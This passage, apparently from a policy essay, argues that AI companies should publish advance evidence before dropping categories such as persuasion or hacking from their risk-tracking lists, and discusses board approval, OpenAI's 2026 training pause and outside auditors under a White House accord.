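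If a company could never remove a category from the list, it might hesitate to add one whose threshold it did not yet understand. Google might not have added harmful manipulation in 2025 if it had been unable to withdraw the category later. An outside body with a veto could also delay urgent additions, unless the rules treated additions and removals differently.

This is a good argument against making removals nearly impossible, but it hardly justifies leaving them unexplained. A company could publish a proposed removal and its evidence a month in advance, and keep running the tests in the meantime. That would hardly slow research, and additions could still take effect immediately. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to say which criterion persuasion failed to meet, and critics could have responded before the testing stopped.

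Experience also suggests that a written rule can have some effect. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 as the first time the company paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. It connected the pause with both the duty to halt at the Critical threshold and the Hugging Face break-in.

A rule tied to a risk category applies only while that category remains on the list. At OpenAI, the person who would have to obey a burdensome rule on hacking can also approve the removal of the hacking category. The main restraints are the board and the embarrassment of dropping a category just as a model reaches its threshold. Both would be much weaker if a company removed the category a year earlier, when no model was close to the threshold.

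### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors may soon provide another check. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

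It isn't yet clear whether these auditors would review a change to a tracked list, since the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. Auditors of internal controls might well check whether a company followed its own procedure, for example whether Anthropic's board approved a change. To judge whether a company should have dropped a category such as chemical weapons, they would also need a standard for which risks belong on the list and access to the evidence behind the decision.
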